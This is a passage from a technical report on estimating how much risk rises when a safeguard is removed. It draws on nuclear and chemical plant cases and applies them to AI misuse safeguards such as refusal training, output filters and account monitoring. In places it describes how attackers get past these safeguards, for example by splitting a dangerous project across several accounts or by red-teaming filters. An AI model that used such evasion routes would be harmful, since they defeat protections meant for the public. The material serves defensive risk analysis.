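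Overestimating the risk from paths that a safeguard doesn't affect leaves the calculated risk increase from removing it unchanged, but distorts ratios and percentages. Poor protection of the model weights made monitoring's RAW look reassuring in the same way. Risk models in the US nuclear industry may have this problem with fire. About 50 plants had adopted, or were adopting, a fire protection standard for which they built detailed risk models. *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications* (Kee and Johnson, 2016) reports an industry consensus that these models substantially overestimated fire risk, probably because they assumed that fires start too often and spread too far. Plant owners benefit from lower risk estimates, so this judgement isn't neutral. But if it is right, every safeguard that has nothing to do with fire has a lower RAW and FV than it should.

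Jamali recommends using realistic inputs throughout, because being more pessimistic about some inputs than others hides which factors matter most. A developer without enough data for that can at least run the model twice, once with pessimistic values for the safeguard under review and once with optimistic values, and report the larger increase in risk.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether a risk model was accurate, but researchers can have several teams assess the risk of the same plant and then compare the results.

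The European Union funded such an exercise, called ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from research institutes, regulators and consultancies analysed the same ammonia storage plant. They had the same documents, visited the site together, questioned the staff and agreed on common assumptions. Each team then used its own methods. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares the results for 11 specified accidents.

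Six of the teams calculated frequencies. Their estimates for the same accident differed by a factor of 12 to about 25,000, depending on the accident, with a median of about 150. The largest difference was for a truck's connection to its unloading arm, which one team expected to break once in 270 years and another once in nearly seven million years.

Lauridsen and colleagues traced much of the spread to ordinary choices. The teams took failure rates from different databases, counted different causes, and disagreed about how much of the year a pipe was in use. They also assumed different lengths for the same pipes, ranging from 5 to 1,500 metres for one of them. The results for that pipe had the smallest spread, so some of the agreement may have been luck.

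The teams agreed more on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. All six ranked the sudden rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely, and four ranked a failure at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. They agreed less on the accidents in between. For example, one team ranked an accident at the truck connection as the second most likely, while another ranked it as the fourth least likely.

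Miller is more pessimistic about rankings, and argues that nobody can reliably rank types of process plant equipment by how often they have large leaks. The uncertainty in each type's leak frequency is often wider than the whole range of frequencies across types. The two findings are compatible, because a ranking is reliable only where the gaps between items are larger than the errors in their estimates.

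The seventh team in ASSURANCE counted the independent failures needed to cause each accident instead of calculating its frequency. Its results were almost the reverse of the other teams'. It ranked the truck tank accident, which every other team had ranked last, among the most likely, and the ship's unloading arm accident among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that counting barriers isn't enough without also judging how good each one is. Top Event Prevention Analysis, which also counts safeguards, has the same weakness.

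None of the teams estimated the effect of removing a safeguard, so the exercise doesn't directly test calculated differences in risk. But the increase from a removal is an absolute frequency, like the figures the teams disagreed about. The teams' own error ranges wouldn't have given much warning of that disagreement. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team's range was much narrower than the spread between the teams. A developer that relies on one team's simulation is therefore likely to underestimate how wrong the result could be.

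### What the evidence says about risk assessment in general

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, looked for evidence on whether quantitative risk assessment (another name for PRA) does what its users claim, and found very little. They divided the claims into three groups.

The strongest claim is that the total is accurate enough to base decisions on. Rae and colleagues judge this false. Different people using an accurate method should get similar answers, but in ASSURANCE and similar exercises the answers commonly differed by a factor of a thousand and sometimes a million. A more modest claim is that putting numbers on risk improves safety more than other methods would for the same effort. They consider this plausible but untested. The weakest claim, that putting numbers on risk has some benefit, is probably true but would hardly justify such an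 expensive method.

Their conclusion about accuracy goes slightly beyond the evidence. The exercises show that a reader can't trust an estimate merely because a competent team produced it, but not that every estimate is wrong. They also provide little evidence about models whose main inputs come from direct tests. For example, an AI developer can measure how often refusal training fails against known attacks, whereas the ammonia teams couldn't measure how often a tank would rupture.

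Rae and colleagues also list flaws in risk assessments, grouped by how much damage they do. At the lowest level, the report doesn't document its methods and sources well enough for anyone to check them. At the next level, the flaws outweigh the uncertainty that the assessment was supposed to measure. These flaws include ignoring human error, software or the way an organisation is run, assuming without good reason that a safeguard works, and overlooking the cumulative effect of several risks. Assessments at the third level contain errors that distort the result without dominating it, and experts can still reasonably dispute those at the top level. Rae and colleagues offer this scale as a hypothesis that needs testing.

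Some of the errors they describe are easy to spot. They once saw a mechanical containment system's probability of failure estimated at 1 in 10⁷² because the analyst had assumed that twelve bolts would fail independently. They also advise being suspicious of any result that exactly meets a target.

Causes missing from a risk model are harder to notice. One engineer was able to compare estimates with actual accidents in a few cases, and those accidents had causes that the analysis had not quantified. Another study compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with their later accident records and found that the analyses were best at predicting physical failures and worst at predicting management and design problems. AI safeguards depend heavily on management and design, including the rules for exempting a customer and the instructions for handling an alert.

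*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), a paper on AI in machines such as robots, goes further and calls quantitative risk assessment unusable because such assessment relies on subjective judgement. It proposes sampling situations from a precise model of the environment and measuring how often the system fails. This could work where the environment is well known and changes slowly. For deliberate misuse, the sample would have to include the methods that future attackers will choose, so choosing the sample would again require subjective judgement.

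Part of a risk model can often be checked even when the total can't. Between 2021 and 2024, 21 groups compared their models of how ammonia spreads through the air with data from old field trials, according to ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*. AI developers can test the early steps of the misuse path against data too, but no trial can measure the last step, the 0.01 chance that a successful attempt ends in catastrophe. An error in that number changes the calculated risk increase from removing any safeguard on the path by the same factor.

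### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, raises an objection that better data wouldn't answer. A fault tree explains an accident by the failure of parts, but she argues that accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as intended. Rae and colleagues report that her examples include the first Ariane 5 rocket, the Mars Polar Lander and an accident at a British chemical plant. In each case, every component met its specification, but the interaction between them caused the accident.

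A fault tree could easily omit an attack in which every AI safeguard works correctly. Suppose an attacker splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and asks them from five accounts. Refusal training allows each question, the filter passes each answer, and monitoring finds nothing unusual in any single account. A tree whose events are "filter misses dangerous text" and "monitoring misses suspicious account" contains no minimal cut set for this attack, so a check that compared different accounts would appear to add nothing.

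An analyst can partly answer the objection by defining failure broadly. If a safeguard fails whenever it doesn't stop a dangerous attempt, then all three failed here, whatever their specifications required, and the tree can include the attack. But someone still has to think of the attack, and the three failures are no longer independent.

Miller describes how ignoring interactions can make a calculated difference in risk have the wrong sign. Companies have built process plants with welded joints instead of flanges (bolted joints that workers can open) because the risk models assign a leak rate to every flange, so fewer flanges mean a lower calculated risk. But workers use flanges to isolate, inspect and maintain equipment, so Miller thinks the plants became less safe. Miller gives no accident figures for such plants, but the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to AI. Staff may learn about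 new attacks from what the filter blocks, and a model that counts the filter only as a barrier would leave out the loss of that information when the filter is removed.

George Apostolakis made a good case for quantitative risk assessment in 2004 without defending the accuracy of the total. According to Rae and colleagues, he argued that trying to quantify risk helps people set priorities, combines knowledge from different disciplines, and shows where they need more research. Watson, another defender, regards the assessment as an argument from stated assumptions to a conclusion, which others can then challenge. On this view, even a flawed model is useful because it forces people to write down what they would otherwise take for granted. For example, someone can object to the filter's 0.05, but they would have no number to object to if a colleague had only reported a feeling that the system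 is safe.

Rae and colleagues doubt that audiences listen carefully to the conditions attached to a risk estimate. An analyst may say that the risk is one in 100 million a year if the failure rates hold and the model is correct, and the audience may remember only "one in 100 million".

The reply gives a persuasive reason to build a risk model, but it doesn't show that a developer may remove a safeguard just because the calculated difference in risk is small. If the model is useful because it exposes assumptions, the developer has to examine those assumptions before acting on the result.

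### Which uses of the number survive

A risk model's most reliable output is its list of scenarios. Kee and Johnson observe that when the NRC evaluates a design, it is more interested in how an accident could happen than in how often. The list is valuable even if every frequency is wrong, because it shows which attacks the safeguard stops and what would be left to stop them if it were removed.

Rankings of safeguards also hold when the gaps are wide and the safeguards are on the same path, because errors in the number of attempts affect them all equally. A developer can reasonably use the model to justify keeping a filter that fails one time in 20 over monitoring that fails one time in five, unless the developer suspects a shared weakness. The model isn't precise enough for choosing between safeguards with nearly equal figures.

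Removing a working safeguard from a system raises its risk if nothing else changes, even when the calculated increase is within the model's uncertainty. Jamali writes that risk analysts typically don't regard differences of less than a factor of about ten as meaningful. None of the three removals in the example would meet that standard, since the largest RAW is 4.8. But the convention suits comparisons between separate designs, each with its own errors. A developer that treated an increase "within the uncertainty" as no increase could remove its safeguards one after another.

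A calculated difference in risk is least reliable when it is used to approve a removal because the increase falls just below a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.0005 a year and removing monitoring adds 0.0004, so the removal passes. It would fail if refusal training let through 11.2% of attempts instead of 10%, and the filter 5.6% instead of 5%. Together, those changes raise the result by only about 25%, whereas the ammonia teams typically disagreed by a factor of 150. Removing the filter adds 0.0019, nearly four times the limit. That figure could also be wrong by a factor of four, but it is still a good enough reason to refuse, because the developer that wants the removal has to justify it.

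A tiny calculated increase in risk leaves more room for error, but no one should take it at face value. Suppose the model puts the increase at one in a million a year, and there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true increase is one in a thousand. The expected increase is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the model's inputs would hardly change this figure. *Probing the Improbable* recommends reproducing the analysis independently, and having one team try to show that the risk is real while another tries to assess it objectively. If two teams that haven't seen each other's work both find a very small increase, the developer has much better evidence than a more precise estimate from either team would provide.

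## Past removals and deferrals justified by risk calculations

In three well-documented cases with known outcomes, people relied on a risk calculation when they removed or postponed a safeguard. The decisions about a radiotherapy machine and a reactor in Ohio went badly. In the third case, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) abolished a requirement for some reactor equipment, and later reviews have not reversed the decision.

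### The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the early 1980s. It treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing an electron beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target. If the strong beam came on while the target was out of position, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

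AECL's earlier radiation therapy machine, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented overdoses even if the computer made a mistake. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

AECL assessed the design with a fault tree in 1983. The tree gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, and four in a billion that it would select the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The analysis covered computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random interference but excluded mistakes in the program. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the analysts assumed that the software had no design problems because much of it came from the Therac-6 and Therac-20,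 where it had run for years without detectable errors.

AECL's fault tree didn't compare the machine with and without interlocks, but such a comparison would have made removing them look safe. With an interlock, an overdose requires both a wrong setting and a failed interlock. Without one, a wrong setting is enough, but the analysts put the probability of that at only a few in a billion. The interlocks would have seemed to add almost no safety because the analysts had assumed that the software would almost never fail.

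The record of the older machines didn't support this assumption. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20's software contained one of the errors that later injured patients on the Therac-25. On the Therac-20, the error only blew fuses, because the hardware stopped the beam. Years without an accident had shown that the software was safe in combination with the interlocks, but AECL treated that record as evidence about the software alone.

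Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six known massive overdoses, some of them fatal. In two cases, an operator corrected a typing mistake so quickly that part of the program missed the change. In another, a counter rolled over to zero and the program skipped a safety check. If the "four in a billion" estimate is the chance per treatment, six overdoses would be expected only after 1.5 billion treatments, far more than the 11 machines could have given in that time.

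AECL made a second calculation after the second overdose. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch, so they modified the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. AECL had calculated the benefit of fixing the switch without establishing that the switch had caused the accident. In 1987, the company agreed to add hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

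Better programming might have prevented these accidents, but it wouldn't have removed the need for interlocks. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the software's requirements, not in its code.

The sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* criticises an analysis that gave every kind of software error the same failure rate, and compares this to using one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that information about how AECL developed and checked the software is incomplete because no one officially investigated the Therac-25 overdoses.

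### The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

The decision at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio concerned an inspection. In spring 2001, inspectors at a plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several of the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's head (its steel lid). If such a crack grew far enough, the nozzle could shoot out and cooling water would escape through the hole.

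In August, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. Inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling at the end of March 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit office, gives the fullest account of what followed. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down but agreed to let it run until 16 February.

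The NRC's risk estimate was a single multiplication. It put the frequency of a cracked nozzle causing a loss of coolant at 0.02 a year, and used FirstEnergy's figure of 0.0027 for the probability that the reactor core would then be damaged:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year

According to GAO, the NRC converted this to a probability of about 5 in a million for the seven weeks of extra operation. (Seven weeks at that rate actually comes to about 7 in a million.)

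Even this estimate was a reason to refuse, because the increase was more than five times the largest that the NRC would normally consider under Regulatory Guide 1.174. It was also roughly equal to the plant's whole baseline core damage frequency. The figure for the seven weeks was ten times the level suggested in the NRC's guidance for temporary relaxations. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. They also disputed that 5 in a million was the number they had used, but GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support this.

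The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down, so its staff applied the five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174. In September 2001, they concluded the plant failed four of the five. GAO found no record of why the NRC later thought the plant could keep running.

FirstEnergy had offered to take some extra precautions during the delay, a package that an NRC official described as "window dressing". One precaution was to lower the operating temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit. NRC staff gave more weight to a promise that one operator would be dedicated to starting the safety equipment if a nozzle came out. After approving the delay, the NRC learned that this operator would also have other duties.

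The calculation covered only cracks that could break off a nozzle. But the cooling water contains boric acid, so a leak can corrode the steel head. The NRC and the industry had assumed that leaking water would flash to steam and leave harmless dry crystals. In the 2003 report for the NRC's advisory committee, K. N. Fleming points out that the risk model treated this unverified assumption as certain. French regulators were less confident in the assumption and required more extensive inspections of the heads at every refuelling. France eventually decided to replace the heads on all its reactors of this type.

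When Davis-Besse shut down in February 2002, workers found three cracked nozzles, consistent with the NRC's predictions. In March, they also found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acid had eaten through the six-inch head down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was bulging slightly and showed signs of cracking. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years. In 2004, the NRC preliminarily estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. FirstEnergy's original plan would have kept the plant running for six more weeks.

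The plant had shown signs of the problem long before. According to GAO, workers had to clean boric acid from the containment building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. FirstEnergy made the cleaning a routine task instead of finding the source.

### How much the risk model was to blame

Fleming defends the risk calculation in two ways. He first argues that including the corrosion would probably have led to the same conclusion, that a few more weeks added only a small, though highly uncertain, risk. This seems too generous given the later estimate of how long the head would have lasted. An analyst who knew about the cavity and expected the head to fail in about a year would have put the frequency of a loss of coolant at about 1 a year instead of 0.02. The same multiplication then gives 0.0027 a year, or about one chance in 2,750 over seven weeks. That seven-week risk is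 about 700 times the level for temporary relaxations, and the calculation assumes that the emergency cooling would have been sufficient for a hole of unknown size.

Fleming also argues, more convincingly, that the case reflects worse on traditional engineering evaluations than on risk modelling, because those evaluations had made the same assumption about boric acid for years. But because a risk model is only as good as the engineering knowledge behind it, the calculation gave the NRC no independent check on the assumption that mattered most.

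It is also unclear how much the estimate influenced the decision. One NRC official told GAO that he had ignored the estimate, while others said they had relied on it heavily. GAO's consultants concluded that it had played an important role. They also thought a proper analysis would have shown so much uncertainty that the estimate's value would have been questionable.

The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report was unbalanced, partly because it didn't acknowledge how heavily the NRC must rely on plant owners for complete and accurate information. This complaint has some merit, because FirstEnergy's records indicated that it had cleaned the head in 2000 when it had not. A risk model that used those records would also have been wrong.

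The risk model included only the inspection's value for finding cracks, but the inspection also revealed a hole that nobody was looking for. A calculation can't include the value of such discoveries, which is the practical effect of the completeness uncertainty described in the previous section.

### The hydrogen recombiners

When reactor fuel overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam and produces hydrogen, which can explode. A hydrogen recombiner removes the gas slowly by combining it with oxygen to form water. The NRC used to require plants to have recombiners, or systems for purging the gas, to handle the limited amount of hydrogen expected after a pipe break in which emergency cooling works.

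In September 2000, NRC staff recommended changing the rules because hydrogen posed a significant risk only in accidents more severe than the one engineers had designed the recombiners for. In that milder accident, hydrogen contributed almost nothing to the chance of a large radioactive release. Recombiners did little in the more severe accidents because melting much of the core can release hydrogen far faster than they can remove it.

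The NRC dropped the requirement for both recombiners and purge systems in September 2003. The final rule, the NRC's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003), also relaxed the standards for equipment that measures hydrogen and oxygen. It kept the safeguards that work in severe accidents:

- Containments of the two smaller types used with boiling water reactors (Mark I and Mark II) must still be filled with nitrogen, so that hydrogen has too little oxygen to burn.
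- Two other types with limited strength or volume, the Mark III and the ice condenser, must still be able to control the hydrogen from a severe accident. They do this with igniters, which burn the gas before it builds up.
- All containments must still keep their air mixed, so that hydrogen doesn't collect in one place.
- Plants must still be able to measure hydrogen, and oxygen as well in the nitrogen-filled containments.

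The analysis also found that the remaining igniters had a weakness. They ran on alternating current, so they wouldn't work if a plant lost all its power, and NRC analyses indicated that Mark III and ice condenser containments were more likely to fail in such a blackout. The NRC could have kept requiring recombiners at those plants until it had settled the question, but it dropped the requirement everywhere and dealt with the igniters separately. The ACRS supported the rule in a letter.

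In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactor cores were severely damaged, and hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings, according to an account published by the NRC. The plant's Mark I containments were filled with nitrogen, but hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings, which had plenty of oxygen. Electric recombiners inside the containments would have had no power and would have been too slow anyway.

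The accident led the NRC to look at hydrogen again, this time including buildings outside the containment. In *Closure of Tier 3 Recommendations 5.2 and 6*, part of a March 2016 paper, NRC staff closed the matter without proposing new requirements. A petitioner had meanwhile asked for stricter rules, but the NRC refused because the petition didn't contain enough new information or argument to justify a change.

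These reviews give the 2003 decision some support, but it is limited because the same agency carried them out, and its notice about the petition (NRC, 2020) shows that the evidence it considered included the studies behind the 2003 rule. Still, Fukushima was a severe test of ideas about hydrogen, and it exposed problems with power supplies and leaks, not a need for recombiners. The risk analysis had already identified that igniters depend on power. In this case, the method helped the NRC drop recombiners, which were aimed at the wrong accident, and pay more attention to igniters, which were better targeted.

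### Why the recombiner decision has held up better

Recombiners would be too slow to help in a severe accident, so the argument against them would hold even if such accidents were 100 times as frequent as the NRC thought. In the other two cases, the reassuring result depended on a low probability that nobody had good evidence for. The interlocks looked unnecessary in AECL's model only because AECL assumed that the software would hardly ever fail, and the estimate for Davis-Besse was as low as it was only because the NRC assumed that the head wasn't corroding.

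The cases also differ in which safeguards remained after the change. The NRC kept nitrogen, igniters and gas monitors, which all address the same danger as the recombiners. On the Therac-25, the software that set up the beam also did much of the checking, so one programming error could make both fail. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson writes that designers still make this mistake and that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

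A recombiner is also a narrower safeguard than an interlock or an inspection. It only removes hydrogen, at a known rate, so engineers could work out fairly completely what they would lose without it.

The NRC also spent three years on the recombiner decision, published its reasoning, and consulted an independent committee. It made the Davis-Besse decision within a few months and did not properly document its reasons. AECL assessed its own product. More time and outside review give other people a chance to question assumptions such as the one about boric acid, though they don't guarantee a right answer.

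We can't tell from three cases which of these differences mattered most. The physical argument is probably the most useful one for a developer to imitate. For example, a developer might show that a particular attack would have to take place through text conversations, which a filter for uploaded images doesn't scan. That is much better evidence for dropping the filter from that attack path than a low estimate of how often anyone will try the attack.

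### Why the cases don't give a success rate

The two failures among these three cases don't show how often decisions based on risk calculations fail, because the cases are not a random sample. The Therac-25 and Davis-Besse are famous because they went wrong, and this section includes the recombiner rule because it is a good example of a decision that went well.

By early 2003, the NRC had approved several hundred changes under Regulatory Guide 1.174, according to Fleming. Many let plants keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for 10 to 14 days instead of three, or inspect fewer pipe welds. The people he interviewed widely regarded the programme as a success, and some of the changes improved safety. NRC officials told GAO that they used the process behind the Davis-Besse decision for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year, though not all of those would have depended on a risk estimate.

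Dividing the known failures by these totals wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because a bad decision may never cause an accident. Suppose the NRC approved 300 changes, each calculated to add 0.00001 a year to the core damage frequency of one reactor. Over ten years, they would cause 300 × 0.00001 × 10 = 0.03 accidents on average. If the true increases were ten times larger, the average would be 0.3, and the chance of no accident would still be about 74%. Ten years without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence that the calculations were right.

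The same problem limits the evidence for the recombiner decision. Roughly 100 US reactors have run for 23 years since the rule changed. At the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, only about 0.1 meltdowns would be expected in that time, so US experience has hardly tested the decision.

The monitoring that the NRC expects after a change is a better source of evidence. An inspection at Davis-Besse proved one of the calculation's assumptions false, even though no accident had happened. A developer that checks its assumptions in the same way can learn something from every removal, even those that never lead to harm.

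## Estimating the effect of removing an AI safeguard

Nuclear engineers can take many failure rates from records of pumps and valves, but AI developers have few such records, so most of their numbers have to come from tests and expert judgement. Three methods turn such evidence into an estimate of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures how long testers need to get around a system's safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses expert judgement about each step of an attack. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors sort a wide range of scenarios into bands of severity and likelihood.

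All three estimate the risk from a whole system, so the analyst has to adapt them to a question about one safeguard.

| Method | Main inputs | Result | How to represent a removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift model | Timed attacks by testers; expert figures on attackers | Expected damage per year | Repeat the timed attacks without the safeguard |
| SaferAI's six-step method | Benchmark scores; expert estimates for each step of an attack | Range of possible annual damage | Add the safeguard as a step of its own, then set its failure probability to 1 |
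| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Assessors' scenarios, evidence and judgement | Severity and likelihood bands | Assess the affected scenarios again without the safeguard |

### From testing time to risk

The researchers who developed the uplift model include Clymer, of Redwood Research, and three people from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

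The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, whose members are paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes, and uses these records to estimate E(r), the extra time an attacker needs to get r answers past the safeguards.

The uplift model combines E(r) with several other inputs:

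- a, the expected number of attempts a year;
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt;
- f(t), the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend;
- p_pre(t), the chance of success after time t with an assistant that has no safeguards;
- Q, the number of requests per day that an attacker makes with that assistant.

The chance of success with safeguards, p_post, follows from

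p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker with r answers has made the same progress either way, but has spent an extra E(r) if the assistant has safeguards. The risk is then

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is R_post minus R_none, the risk if the developer never releases the assistant. (The printed formula for R_none contains p_pre, apparently by mistake.)

To estimate the effect of removing a safeguard, the developer repeats the red team's test without it, obtains a shorter E(r), and recalculates R_post. Subtracting the original R_post from the new one cancels R_none, so the developer doesn't need to know how often attackers would succeed without AI. The calculated increase is still proportional to the number of attempts and the damage, so if the estimate of either is ten times too low, the increase will be too.

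For the misuse path in the running example, suppose an attack takes 60 days with an unprotected assistant, at five requests a day, so the attacker needs 300 answers. With all three safeguards, each answer takes an extra 1.2 days, which lengthens the attack by 360 days to 420. Only one attacker in a thousand would keep going that long. With 10 attempts a year and a 0.01 chance that a completed attempt ends in catastrophe, the frequency of catastrophe is 10 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, as before. Without the output filter, each answer takes only 0.4 extra days, so the attack lasts 180 days. Twenty attackers in a thousand would persist, and the frequency is 0.002 a year, also as before.

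The two models would give different results for some removals, because safeguards in the uplift model add time instead of multiplying probabilities. In that model, removing the filter changes the result only if some attackers would give up after more than 180 days but before 420. If nobody would spend 180 days, the model gives an increase of zero, however many answers the filter blocks.

### What the uplift model leaves out

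Clymer and colleagues evaluate account bans separately, because bans would keep interrupting the red team. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how hard it is to get around the identity checks and open a new account, which a second team measures.

A developer could therefore estimate the effect of dropping bans by setting the penalty to zero, without any new tests. This would probably underestimate the effect, because the testers had a reason to avoid bans and may have worked more cautiously and slowly than attackers would without bans.

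The safety case also needs only an upper limit on the total risk, so Clymer and colleagues want the tests to give a lower bound on how well the safeguards work. The developer can't simply reuse the same inputs to estimate the effect of removing the safeguard under review, because underestimating how well it works makes removing it look less risky.

The model makes six assumptions, some of which the paper acknowledges are false. It assumes that the number of attempts a year is fixed, so it can't account for a removal that attracts more attackers. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The safety case considers only novices, so it leaves out any benefit a safeguard has in stopping experts. The paper calls this a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that it is generally more helpful than having no model.

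The model's simulation of a sudden failure could be particularly useful for evaluating removals. In one example, all the safeguards stop working at once, and the estimated risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit because attackers need time to complete their attempts. A developer could simulate the loss of one safeguard in the same way to find out how quickly it would have to restore that safeguard. This method works only for attacks that need weeks or months of help, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster attacks as an open question.

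### Asking experts about each step

Murray works at SaferAI, an organisation that builds quantitative models of AI risk. SaferAI published its method in December 2025 and has applied it in depth only to cyberattacks. The method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
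3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose evidence about what an AI model can do, usually its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each number would change if the attackers had a model of a given ability.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation to get a range of possible annual damage.

SaferAI calls the result of the third step the baseline risk, meaning the risk without AI. The baseline for removing a safeguard is instead the risk with the AI system and all its safeguards in place.

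In the fifth step, an expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. The model's ability is defined by the hardest benchmark task it can reliably solve. "Full access" means that the model's safeguards don't hinder the group, so the estimates don't include the effect of any safeguard that an analyst could remove.

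The analyst can fix this by adding the safeguard to the scenario as a separate event, with a failure probability from tests, and then setting that probability to 1 to represent the safeguard's removal. Alternatively, the experts could answer each question twice, with and without the safeguard. This would take a lot of expert time, since Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who are already hard to find.

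If the experts do answer twice, the analyst should compare each expert's two answers before combining them. Suppose one expert expects $1 million of damage a year with the filter and $2 million without it, while another expects $100 million and $200 million. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both expect removing the filter to double the damage. The two combined ranges would overlap almost completely, so someone who saw only those ranges might conclude that the filter hardly matters.

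SaferAI also uses language models to simulate experts, which makes it much easier to ask twice. The simulated experts' answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when SaferAI based the question on one or the other of two related benchmarks, but this consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

The evidence that human reviewers notice bad numbers is slightly better. SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. However, the test involved only one reviewer, and the probabilities concerned attacks without AI, which he knew from experience. Nobody has comparable experience of attacks using a model that doesn't exist yet.

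### Independence and shared causes in SaferAI's models

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies how its parameters depend on each other. Experts estimate each stage of an attack assuming the earlier stages succeeded. But the model doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work. SaferAI has since said that its cyber models treat all parameters as independent, which it called a limiting assumption.

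The method could represent some of these links because it uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of one event can depend on others. For example, an analyst can add the attacker's skill as a shared cause of success at several stages.

When the network contains shared causes, marking a safeguard as failed gives a different result from marking it as removed. In the earlier example, 2% of attempts use a method that defeats both refusal training and the filter. If the analyst marks the filter as *failed*, the software raises the probability that the attacker used this method. The chance that refusal training also fails then rises to 0.36, and the calculated frequency of catastrophes from misuse is 10 × 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0072 a year.

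If the developer has switched the filter off, the earlier figures still hold. Refusal training fails with probability 0.118, and the frequency is 0.0024 a year, a third of the other figure. Jackson and colleagues describe the do-calculus, computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical framework for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. An analyst modelling a removal should use this kind of calculation instead of entering the failure as an observation.

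SaferAI also sets the "leak" term in its networks to zero. This term normally accounts for ways an attack could succeed that the model doesn't include, so the networks omit any benefit a safeguard has from blocking them.

### Wide coverage and coarse bands

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment deliberately give up precision for breadth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

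Assessors work through a catalogue of what the AI system can do, what it knows, how it connects to the world, and which parts of society it could harm. For each entry, they write scenarios and trace the steps from the system to the harm. They give each scenario a likelihood band and one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. They record their evidence and assumptions in a workbook, which combines the results into a report card.

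Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because an exact probability would suggest more knowledge than anyone has about an unprecedented event. Bands are sensible for a broad survey, but they can hide the effect of removing a safeguard. Suppose each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, with boundaries at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 a year. The baseline risk in the running example is 0.0005. Removing account monitoring raises it to 0.0009, which is in the same band, so the report card stays the same even though the risk has nearly doubled. Removing the filter instead raises the risk to 0.0024, which is in the next band up. If the baseline had been 0.00095, an increase of only 0.0001 would also have moved the risk up a band.

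A developer should therefore use this method mainly to find out what a safeguard protects against. In bottleneck analysis, one of its techniques, assessors hold every feature of the system fixed except one and ask what harm would become possible if that feature reached its highest plausible level.

The paper's examples of features include unrestricted internet access. Before removing isolation from the internet, a developer could apply bottleneck analysis to internet access and list the scenarios it makes possible. Assessors would then consider internet access in combination with other features, since it may matter much more for a system that also has extensive cybersecurity knowledge. The analyst could add any scenarios missing from the fault tree before calculating the risk increase.

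### Recalculating a published estimate

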